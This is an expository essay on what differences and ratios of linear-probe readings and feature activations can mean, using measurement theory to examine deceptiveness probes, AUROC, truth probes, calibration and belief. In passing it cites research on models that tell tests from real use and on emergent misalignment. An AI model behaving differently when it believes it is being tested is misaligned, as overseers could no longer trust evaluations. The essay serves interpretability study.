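# What differences and ratios of probe scores and feature activations say about a language model

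## Scales, scores and the properties they stand for

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Researchers have found many cases in which a single number computed from that vector tracks something a person can name, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt belongs to a test. They treat such numbers as measurements and compare them across inputs, moments in a conversation and models. Measurement theory, a field that developed across physics, psychology and mathematics, studies which comparisons a set of numbers supports.

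Suppose a researcher takes one of these numbers to indicate deceptiveness, and it is 1 on a model's first answer, 2 on the second and 4 on the third. She could report that deceptiveness rose between the second and third answers, that it rose by more than it had between the first and second, or that it doubled. The arithmetic behind each report is trivial and correct, but the reports need very different amounts of evidence, and most of the difficulty is in working out how much each one needs.

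### From activations to readings

A *direction* is a vector in the same space as the activations which researchers associate with a named concept. The usual instrument for turning a direction into a number is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a label or a quantity from the activation. It computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

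Suppose a probe on two-number activations has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0. The activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation (4, 2) scores 4, and so does (0, 5), which points in a different direction, because the probe reduces each vector to a single number. If b is changed to −1, the scores 2 and 4 become 1 and 3. The second score is now three times the first instead of twice, although the network hasn't changed.

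*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early and influential use of such probes. They trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks, separately from the networks themselves, to see how well each layer's numbers predicted the answer to a task. A successful probe shows only that the information is *linearly decodable* at that layer. The information may still be present if the probe fails, because a non-linear probe might recover it.

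The word "score" covers at least three different numbers. A *reading* is the output of w·h + b on one input. *Probe performance* is how well a probe predicts over a whole dataset. *Steering strength* is the multiple of a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by probes both to measure and to steer. The names are easy to confuse. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a practice in which researchers measure how far apart two groups of activations lie along a direction and report that separation as a score for the model. The separation depends on the dataset and the direction as well as the model, and it can't be determined from a single answer.

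### Stevens's scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years without reaching agreement. Their test case was the sone scale of loudness, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to make. One member held that a quantitative law about sensation is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations together. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), arguing that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed while still serving their purpose. Later writers call the allowed changes *permissible transformations*.

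On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers give only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the gaps between numbers have no meaning. Any increasing function is a permissible transformation. On an *interval* scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the property, but the zero is a convention. The permissible transformations are x → ax + b with a > 0, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a *ratio* scale, the zero is fixed, so the only permissible transformations are x → ax with a > 0, such as converting inches to feet. Stevens also had a *nominal* scale, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

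The classes are nested, because every function ax also has the form ax + b, with b = 0, and every function ax + b with a positive is increasing. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more information its numbers contain.

Stevens proposed a practical test for doubtful cases. If the values serve as well as before after a constant is added to all of them, the scale is not a ratio scale. If they still serve as well after being squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either. Squaring can change the order of probe scores because they are often negative (−3 is less than 2, but 9 is greater than 4), whereas cubing always preserves order.

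### Representation and uniqueness

Stevens's rule leaves open what justifies assigning the numbers in the first place. The representational theory of measurement, which mathematicians and psychologists developed from the 1950s on, addresses this with proofs. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, split the work into two problems. The existence problem is whether, given some things and the observable relations among them, there is an assignment of numbers that mirrors those relations. A *representation theorem* gives conditions under which there is. The uniqueness problem is how much two such assignments can differ. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes this, and so determines the scale type.

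Rigid rods are the standard example. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, which gives an order. Two rods laid end to end match some third rod, which gives a way of combining them. The theorem gives conditions under which there is a function f from rods to positive numbers such that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b, and f(a and b end to end) = f(a) + f(b). Several of these conditions can be tested on actual rods. The order in which two rods are joined must not matter. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. Enough copies of any rod, however short, must exceed any other rod when laid end to end.

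Once we choose one rod as the unit and give it a number, counting fixes the numbers for all the others. If seven copies of the unit match a longer rod, every function that meets the conditions must give that rod seven times the unit's number. We can use smaller units for rods that fall between whole counts. Any two of these functions therefore differ only by a positive multiplier, so length is a ratio scale. If we had observed only which of two rods is longer, any increasing function of length would have worked equally well. Hand (1996) makes the general point in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* that each further relation the numbers must reflect shrinks the set of acceptable assignments.

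Hand also retells an example from the philosopher Brian Ellis, in which we combine two rods by placing them at a right angle instead of end to end and taking the hypotenuse as the result. Rods of 3 and 4 then combine to 5, so the numbers that add correctly are the squares of the ordinary lengths (9 + 16 = 25). A ruler marked with these squares is legitimate, and it gives four times the number to a rod that is twice as long by the ordinary ruler. So even a ratio scale depends on which operation its numbers represent.

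A representation theorem for deceptiveness would need a set of a model's answers and a relation, "at least as deceptive as", that can be established without looking at the probe. Careful judges might supply that relation, and one could check that their judgments are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as deceptive as B, and B as C, then A is at least as deceptive as C. This would give an ordinal scale. A stronger scale would require a way to compare the gaps between answers or to combine answers, and there is no established way to combine lies as one combines lengths by laying rods end to end. Activations can be added, but it is a separate hypothesis that the deceptiveness of two answers adds up along with them. An interval scale may still be possible without a combining operation, since Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 that the order of two attributes' joint effects on a third can sometimes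 yield one, but someone would have to find that or other evidence for deceptiveness.

### Three claims about 1, 2 and 4

Hand uses a criterion from a 1965 paper by Adams and colleagues to decide which statements numbers support. A statement is *meaningful*, relative to a scale, if its truth value is the same under every permissible transformation of that scale. In this technical sense, a false statement can be meaningful, provided it stays false under every permissible transformation.

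The three answers in the opening example, A, B and C, have readings of 1, 2 and 4. The table shows whether the three reports still hold under one transformation from each class.

| Transformation | A, B, C become | Is C above B? | Is the rise from B to C larger than from A to B? | Is C twice B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 4 | yes | yes (2 against 1) | yes |
| 3x (permissible on a ratio scale) | 3, 6, 12 | yes | yes (6 against 3) | yes |
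| 3x + 10 (permissible on an interval scale) | 13, 16, 22 | yes | yes (6 against 3) | no (1.375 times) |
| 1/(1 + e^−x) (permissible on an ordinal scale) | 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 | yes | no (0.10 against 0.15) | no (1.11 times) |

A claim about order holds on ordinal, interval and ratio scales. A comparison of differences still holds when every score x is replaced by ax + b with a positive, because b cancels in the subtraction and multiplying by a doesn't change which difference is larger. The ratio of two differences also stays the same, so "the second rise was twice the first" is safe on an interval scale, but "C is twice B" requires a ratio scale.

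The function in the last row is the logistic function, which a standard classifier applies to its raw output to get a probability. Two researchers with the same probe and the same three answers could disagree about which rise was larger only because one reports raw readings and the other probabilities.

A claim has to hold under every transformation the scale allows, because it can hold under any one of them by coincidence. For example, taking logarithms to base 2 changes the readings from 1, 2 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2. The two rises become equal, but C is still twice B. Even on a ratio scale, "the reading rose by 2" fails without a unit, since tripling the numbers makes the rise 6. "The rod grew by 2" needs a unit for the same reason.

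### The reading and the property

The discussion so far has covered what follows if the readings form a scale of some type. It is harder to determine what that scale measures.

When w has length 1 and b is 0, w·h is a projection that measures how far the activation h extends along the direction w, in the units in which the network computes. If it goes from 2 to 4, the projection has doubled. The model is twice as deceptive only if zero projection also corresponds to no deceptiveness and equal increases in projection correspond to equal increases in deceptiveness across the whole scale, and the doubling is not evidence for either condition.

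Temperature has the same gap between instrument and property. *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 86 and 140, a ratio of about 1.63. In kelvin, where zero is the absence of temperature, they are about 303 and 333, so the hotter object is about 10 per cent hotter. The column of liquid in a thermometer, however, has a length in millimetres, which can double without the temperature doubling.

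The spacing of a scale is also open to doubt. Tal recounts a problem the physicist Ernst Mach raised in 1896, that different thermometer fluids expand at rates that are not linearly related. Two thermometers with different fluids can therefore both show that one day was hotter than another, while one shows a larger rise in the morning and the other a larger rise in the afternoon. Mach concluded that calling two temperature intervals equal has no definite meaning until people agree on a standard fluid. Similarly, two probes trained on different data for the same concept could rank inputs the same way but differ on which gaps between them are larger, and for most concepts nobody has agreed on a standard.

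Comparing instruments can partially check whether scores form a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rates language models' ability on sequence puzzles, using a reference model to set each puzzle's difficulty. If the abilities form a ratio scale, the paper argues, changing the reference model should change only the unit, as in converting kelvin to Rankine (an absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees). It should not add an offset, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The test is whether the line relating the two sets of abilities has a zero intercept. A high correlation is not enough, because adding a constant leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged. The paper describes this comparison as only an empirical check on a possibility.

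Hand discusses hunger, an example closer to deceptiveness. Psychologists have used the amount of food an animal eats as a measure of its hunger. The amount of food is on a ratio scale, since zero grams is no food and 40 grams is twice 20. But the logarithm of the amount could measure hunger just as well, and it gives different ratios and different spacing between values. Hand concludes that the amount eaten is "at best ordinal" as a measure of hunger. He contrasts this with weighing an object on a spring, where we read a length and report a weight. That practice is sound because Hooke's law connects the extension of the spring to the force on it, and weight has a ratio scale of its own. No such law connects the amount eaten to hunger, or a probe score to deceptiveness.

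On the operational theory of measurement, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, there is no distinction between a score and the property it stands for. An attribute is whatever the measuring procedure measures, so "deceptiveness" would be the reading on this probe, and "twice as deceptive" would be true whenever the reading doubles. Hand is fairly sympathetic to this view where the aim is prediction and everybody uses the same procedure. But a second probe trained on different data would measure a different attribute, and a doubled reading on the first would imply nothing about lying as other people understand it. Researchers who report such results seldom want to accept these consequences. They usually mean something closer to what Hand calls the classical theory, on which the attribute has a quantitative structure of its own and measurement discovers it. "Twice as deceptive"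 might then be true, but someone would have to show that deceptiveness is a quantity and how the reading depends on it.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed applying measurement theory to AI as a whole. His table of scale types puts leaderboard ranks on an ordinal scale, a hypothetical ability score from a statistical model of test answers on an interval scale, and training time, energy use and parameter count on ratio scales. None of its examples come from activations. Perrier does note that a network's weights can be read directly, like a voltage, but that what they mean for its behaviour remains unclear, and he names this as a challenge for interpretability. His most usable suggestion is that each measurement claim should declare the empirical things and relations it covers, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the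 transformations that would preserve the claim's empirical content. The paper is an extended abstract and doesn't work any of this out for a real case.

On the form for a deceptiveness probe, the number system is the real line and the mapping is w·h + b, but the other two entries usually stay blank.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement theory, a branch of psychometrics, to evaluation. Under this theory, an instrument must work the same way regardless of who does the rating or what is being rated, and the data must fit the model rather than the model being adjusted to fit the data. Researchers rarely hold probes to requirements like these.

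### What AUROC measures

The evidence that a probe works normally comes from its performance, and a common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every positive case gets a higher reading than every negative case, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve.

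Suppose two deceptive answers have readings of 2 and 4, and two honest answers have readings of 1 and 3. The deceptive answer has the higher reading in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs (2 over 1, 4 over 1 and 4 over 3), so AUROC is 0.75. Cubing all the readings or replacing the 4 with 400 leaves AUROC at 0.75, because it depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher reading. AUROC stays the same under any increasing transformation, just as medians and percentiles keep their place in Stevens's account. So even a perfect AUROC is no evidence about the spacing of the readings or about a zero point.

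AUROC also tests only part of the order, because it compares positives with negatives and never two positives with each other. An AUROC of 1 shows that the probe scored the deceptive answers above the honest ones. It doesn't show that a higher score among the deceptive answers goes with more deception, and that claim is the weakest of the three reports in the opening example.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example of a score that separates two classes perfectly but also varies with another property. Let T be the property of interest, such as whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, and let N be a nuisance, such as whether it is positive about the food. Each is 0 or 1. The example compares T itself with a second score, T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for bad service and 1 or 1.5 for good service. Both scores separate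 good service from bad perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the second score can be 50 per cent higher for one review with good service than for another solely because of the food. Test accuracy alone cannot reveal this problem, so the paper recommends holding T fixed and checking whether the score still changes with N.

### How a direction gets its name

A direction in a network comes without a label, and researchers attach one in roughly four ways.

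Researchers may name a probe's score after the property marked in labelled examples, which they use to train the probe to tell positive cases from negative ones. Such labels rank the examples on two levels, positive and negative.

They may take it from contrasting prompts: run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, average the activations of each set, and subtract. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both methods to look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Four of its ten probes are differences between evaluation prompts and deployment prompts, one of them built from sixteen pairs of prompts and two from a single pair each; it trained the other six on reasoning traces. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives a formula for a variant. The model answers 20 to 24 neutral questions under each of two opposed system prompts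 (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and the direction is

v ∝ (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ½(Var⁺ + Var⁻),

the difference between the two average activations divided by the average of their variances. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The recipe fixes where v points and leaves its length open, so the unit of any reading along v is somebody's choice. *Don't Ask* compares its readings by rank correlation, for which the unit does not matter.

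The wording of the prompts affects a probe direction much more than the choice of items does. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, two directions built from different framings of one concept are far less aligned than two built from the same framing on separate halves of the items. Differences between models accounted for only a small share of the variation in the number the method reports.

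Researchers may also name a direction after the inputs that activate it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Researchers collect the texts on which one coefficient is largest and name the direction after what those texts have in common. The name is therefore based mainly on texts with large coefficients, and it may not fit texts where the coefficient is small.

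Finally, researchers may name a direction by its effect when they add it to the activations. If the model's answers become flattering, they call it the flattery direction. Unlike the other three kinds of evidence, this kind is causal, but it concerns what happens when an experimenter changes the activations, not readings taken when the activations are left unchanged.

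## Truth probes: from log-odds to claims about belief

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers write statements such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Kenya", label each one true or false, run it through the language model and record the activation h at its last token. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the reading w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with 800 true and 800 false statements to find out whether a model that plays Aristotle or Darwin also changes what it represents as true.

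The usual fitting method is logistic regression. It applies the logistic function to each reading s to get a probability that the label is "true",

p = 1/(1 + e^−s),

and chooses w and b so that the actual labels come out as probable as possible. Solving for s gives s = log(p/(1 − p)). The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the label, so the reading is a *log-odds*. A reading of 0 means even odds. A reading of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88, and a reading of 4 means odds of about 54.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.98.

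If a truth probe assigns log-odds of 2 to one statement and 4 to another, the second has twice the log-odds, 7.4 times the odds and a probability about 11 per cent higher. Whether it looks "twice as true" therefore depends on which of the three the researcher reports.

A probe's reading measures how strongly the activation predicts a label that the researchers assigned, given the statements the probe was trained on. A reading of 4 instead of 2 doesn't make a statement truer, just as a blood test can raise the odds that a woman is pregnant from 7 to 1 to 55 to 1 without making her more pregnant. The reading also doesn't measure how firmly the model holds the statement to be true.

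### The zero depends on the mix of statements

Bayes' rule splits a correct log-odds into two parts:

log-odds of "true" given h = log(share of true statements / share of false statements) + log(frequency of h among true statements / frequency of h among false statements).

The first part of the log-odds, the log of the ratio of true to false statements, is the same for every statement. It is log 1 = 0 if half the statements are true, and log(1/9), or about −2.2, if one in ten is. So if the share of true statements falls from 50 to 10 per cent and the distribution of activations within the true and false groups doesn't change, the correct log-odds for every statement fall by about 2.2.

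| | 50% of statements true | 10% of statements true |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 2 (probability 0.88) | −0.2 (probability 0.45) |
| Second statement | 4 (probability 0.98) | 1.8 (probability 0.86) |
| Difference | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio | 2 | about −9 |

Subtracting 2.2 from the scores of 2 and 4 preserves their difference but makes their ratio meaningless. A trained probe doesn't make this correction itself, because its constant b reflects the share of true statements in the training set.

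The second part of the formula has a natural zero: it is zero when an activation is equally common among true and false statements. A researcher who reports only that part can say that one activation provides twice as much evidence as another. This is still a claim about evidence for a label, but it holds whatever the share of true statements.

### The unit depends on the penalty

Suppose each activation has a single entry, which is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, and b is 0. Any positive w classifies every statement correctly. The probe assigns the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w), which approaches 1 as w grows. A larger w always fits better, so logistic regression has no solution and the readings have no unit.

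The same thing happens whenever some direction separates the two labels completely. Such a direction nearly always exists for real activations, because they have so many entries. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two main models in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, has 8,192 entries. In a space with that many dimensions, some direction will separate 1,600 points in general position however we label them, even at random.

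Researchers get round this by adding a penalty for large weights, a practice called *regularisation*. The fitting procedure then minimises

C × (total prediction loss) + ½ × (length of w)²,

where the researcher chooses C, and a smaller C means a heavier penalty. Sturgeon and colleagues used C = 0.01. In the one-entry example with 1,600 statements, that choice gives w ≈ 1.97, so every true statement gets odds of about 7 to 1. With C = 1, w is about 5.64 and the odds are about 280 to 1. With C = 100, w is about 9.71 and the odds are about 16,500 to 1. The data, the ranking and the accuracy are identical in all three cases.

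When the probe's direction has thousands of entries, changing C also turns it a little, which can alter the order of some statements as well as the unit. Rescaling the activations before training has a similar effect because it changes the weights that the penalty applies to. If the true and false statements overlap along every direction, logistic regression has a solution without any penalty, and the amount of overlap sets the unit. Adding a penalty then makes the readings smaller than they would be without one.

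### What calibration repairs

A probe is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 88 per cent of the statements with a reading near 2 are true. Researchers can calibrate a probe after training with Platt scaling. Using statements kept out of the training set, they fit two numbers, a and c, so that a·s + c gives the correct log-odds as nearly as possible. Here a corrects the unit and c corrects the zero. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same.

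The repaired readings are log-odds of the label among statements like those used for the repair, but they don't give a particular statement a unique log-odds. If half the statements in a set are true, a probe that reads 0 on every statement is calibrated on that set, even though it can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Probes at two layers can both be calibrated and still give the same statement readings of 1 and 3, because the layers provide different evidence about the label. At most one of those readings could be the model's own degree of confidence, and calibration can't determine which.

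### A good order with a wrong zero

A language model's output can also have a misplaced zero. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models the premises of an argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. They used 30 argument structures in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 valid conclusions, and made an invalid version of each with a single change of meaning, usually by turning a positive statement into a negative one. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

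They then looked at the *margin*, the model's raw output for YES minus its raw output for NO. The margin has the same form as a reading, although it involves no probe. It equals u·h, where h is the activation at the last layer and the model's own output weights determine u. It is also the log-odds that the model answers YES, rather than that the conclusion is valid. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is positive.

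The margins ranked the items well. In the base model, before instruction tuning, their AUROC was 0.91, but their average was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES almost every time. In the tuned version, which answered YES 1,200 times, the AUROC was 0.887 and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Villuri and colleagues corrected the tuned model's answers by subtracting a constant from every margin. They fitted the constant on 29 of the 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The constant was about 2.93, and subtracting it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. At a margin of 2.93, the model gives YES about 19 times the probability of NO, although the conclusion is about as likely to be invalid as valid. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and requires knowing only that half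 the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. They brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged.

The repair adds the same constant to every margin, so it changes the ratios between margins but not their differences. The correct zero varied with the wording of the question. When Villuri and colleagues applied the fitted constant to other phrasings, accuracy was 77 to 83 per cent where the margins were off by a similar amount, and 63 to 75 per cent where the amounts differed by two standard deviations. The repair couldn't fix some failures, because adding a constant doesn't change how the margins rank. When they asked a 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC was 0.03 for one order of the options, which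 means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

A linear probe on the tuned 0.6B model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.964, modestly better than the margin. Part of the probe's score came from the wording of the conclusions alone.

Truth probes also lack a natural zero. Sturgeon and colleagues found that putting a statement into a chat format shifts the readings, so they report contrasts instead of raw numbers. To compare models, they rescale the readings so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1, much as Celsius used freezing and boiling water. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, falsehoods that the figures would have believed averaged 0.43 on this scale, and statements that were accepted then and are true now averaged 0.86. The ratio of these averages is 0.5, but it depends on which falsehoods define 0, so it doesn't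 show that the model believed the old errors half as strongly. If the reference falsehoods had been sillier, with readings 0.2 lower, the ratio would have been 0.59.

Their main comparison is between changes in scores. Fine-tuning on a historical figure raised the scores of falsehoods that the figure would have believed by only 0.05. In a model with *emergent misalignment*, where narrow fine-tuning has led to broadly harmful behaviour, the scores of falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28. We could say that the second rise was more than five times the first if both were on the same scale, because this is a ratio of differences. However, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. Shared fixed points make two such probes agree at 0 and 1, but not necessarily in between, as with Mach's thermometers.

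### From "true" to "believed"

Everything so far concerns a label that people gave to statements. Many researchers want to go further and treat the probe's reading as what the model *believes*, but the early evidence for this was poor. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes, which were multilayer neural networks, classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of these facts to the training set, along with negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

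Later work by Bürger and colleagues, recounted in Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), offers an explanation. They found two directions related to truth, one that applies to statements in general and one that is sensitive to whether the statement is negated. Suppose the second direction gives 1 to true affirmative statements and −1 to false ones, but reverses these scores for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, and if it relies on the second, it will get every negated statement wrong. Probes have improved since 2023. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-8B trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on several topics.

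Levinstein and Herrmann raise a second objection that applies however well the probes perform. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, such as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that tracked either of these would be just as accurate on these statements. Adding negations to the training set rules out some of these properties, but no set of statements that people can label with confidence rules out all of them.

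A probe's probability needn't be the model's own, even when it is accurate. Suppose a man forecasts whether share prices will rise or fall by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they aren't his uncle's opinions. Similarly, training penalises a probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe will use whatever in the activations makes them more accurate, regardless of how the model uses it.

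Some probes dispense with labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. For probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, it minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term favours probabilities that sum to 1, and the second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the second term also makes the probabilities useless as degrees of confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probabilities to the extremes however uncertain the model is. When they tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the last layer the probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

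### Conditions for a belief, and what they do for the scale

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* requires the beliefs to be logically consistent or, if they come in degrees, to obey the axioms of probability. It also requires them to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. *Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the location of cities to the size of numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output.

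Coherence is the condition that bears most on what the numbers mean. Suppose exactly one of three statements is true, and someone's degrees of belief in them, or *credences*, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These sum to 1, as the probability axioms require. Squaring them gives 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, which keeps the order but sums to 0.38. If the axioms hold across a rich enough set of statements, any increasing transformation that changes the numbers will violate them. Credences would then be fixed more tightly than lengths, which depend on a choice of unit, and "twice as probable" would be meaningful. But one could still write the same credences as log-odds, which combine by a different rule, like the lengths on Ellis's ruler of squares. "Twice as strongly believed" would therefore be ambiguous unless one specified probabilities or log-odds.

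Decision theorists usually derive a person's credences from her choices between bets, using representation theorems. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt this can work for language models, because nobody can pay a model and it isn't clear that a model has preferences. They propose looking for credences in the activations, so it matters whether the numbers from truth probes obey the probability axioms.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used calibrated probes with the three labels from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which are true, false and neither. For two statements P and x, they applied the probes to P alone, to x alone, and to the sentence "Given x, P", which gives three probabilities for each, or nine in all. They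 interpreted "Given x, P" using a three-valued logic in which it is neither true nor false when x is false. It follows, for example, that "Given x, P" can't have a higher probability of being true than P has. These constraints differ from those of textbook probability, where the conditional probability of P given x is often higher than the probability of P.

The nine numbers were rarely exactly coherent. Dies and colleagues calculated the smallest adjustment that would make them so. Its median size, as a root mean square over the nine numbers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subject areas (city locations, medical indications and word definitions). For example, an adjustment of 0.062 could raise one of a statement's three probabilities by about 0.13, lower another by the same amount, and leave the other seven numbers unchanged.

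Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as approximately coherent, which seems fair, but this is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. They trained the probe for conditionals on labels derived from the same account of conditionals that underlies the test, so a probe that had learned those labels well would give nearly coherent probabilities whatever the model believed. The test also covers only two statements at a time, and probabilities can be coherent for every pair of statements but incoherent for three together. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that coherence can't distinguish truth from other properties, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed also obeys the probability axioms.

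*Latent Coherence* (2026) ran a similar test without activations, using the probability judgments of seven frontier models. It checked them against the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of rain tomorrow must equal the average of its probabilities with and without a storm tonight, weighted by how likely each case is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent violations were a sign of factual error. If a probe's numbers were less coherent than a model's stated probabilities, there would be little reason to prefer the probe's numbers as the model's credences.

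### Attitudes and behaviour

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes truth probes as part of a larger project, *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as belief, desire or credence, directed at a proposition such as "it is hot outside". The project requires knowing which proposition is involved as well as which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" occur both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the proposition, since the system might believe it, want it or merely suppose it. Chalmers's long-term goal is a *thought log*, which would list a system's attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, one line of the log records a judgment with "credence 0.8" that a certain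 move will win.

Truth probes do not yet provide such a line. Chalmers notes that probing needs examples whose truth is already known, which are hard to find outside artificial settings such as board games. Probing applies to belief-like attitudes, but there is no obvious way to extend it to probabilities or goals. He also observes that credence has an absolute scale from 0 to 1, whereas degree of desire has no obvious absolute scale and may just be a matter of preferring one thing to another. A complete log would therefore contain numbers on more than one type of scale.

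Friedman and Duede think that research of this kind relies on the wrong evidence for belief. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can guide behaviour, occur across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances, since belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe that predicts true and false labels is too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers should instead observe what models do across many different contexts.

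Herrmann and Levinstein take nearly the opposite view of the evidence, since a language model's behaviour consists only of text, while its activations are fully open to inspection. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that probe readings alone would mislead. Besides training models on historical figures' answers, they used a more thorough method, Open Character Training, which starts from a written constitution for each character. On Llama 3.3 70B, this method raised probe readings for the relevant falsehoods by 0.124, less than half the rise of 0.28 in the misaligned model. Yet the character-trained models defended the characters' false beliefs under challenge 62 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the misaligned model. Larger changes in readings therefore did not accompany more frequent defence of falsehoods, though the comparison is rough because the two groups faced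 different statements.

Behaviour could also give truth probes an independent ranking of beliefs, which they lack. If a model gives up one statement under mild pressure and keeps another under heavy pressure, that is a reason to rank the second as more firmly held. The study by Dies and colleagues goes some way towards such a ranking. For each statement P that their probe classifies as believed, they measure the fraction of other statements that the model could take as given without the probability of P falling below a threshold. They call this fraction the *stability* of the belief. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among all the statements classified as believed. Because stability depends only on which probabilities fall below the threshold, applying the same increasing function to all the probabilities and the threshold wouldn't change it.

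Among beliefs with matched probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject area. So two statements with the same probability can differ in how easily a user can talk the model out of them, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by strength of belief.

### Propositions as an index

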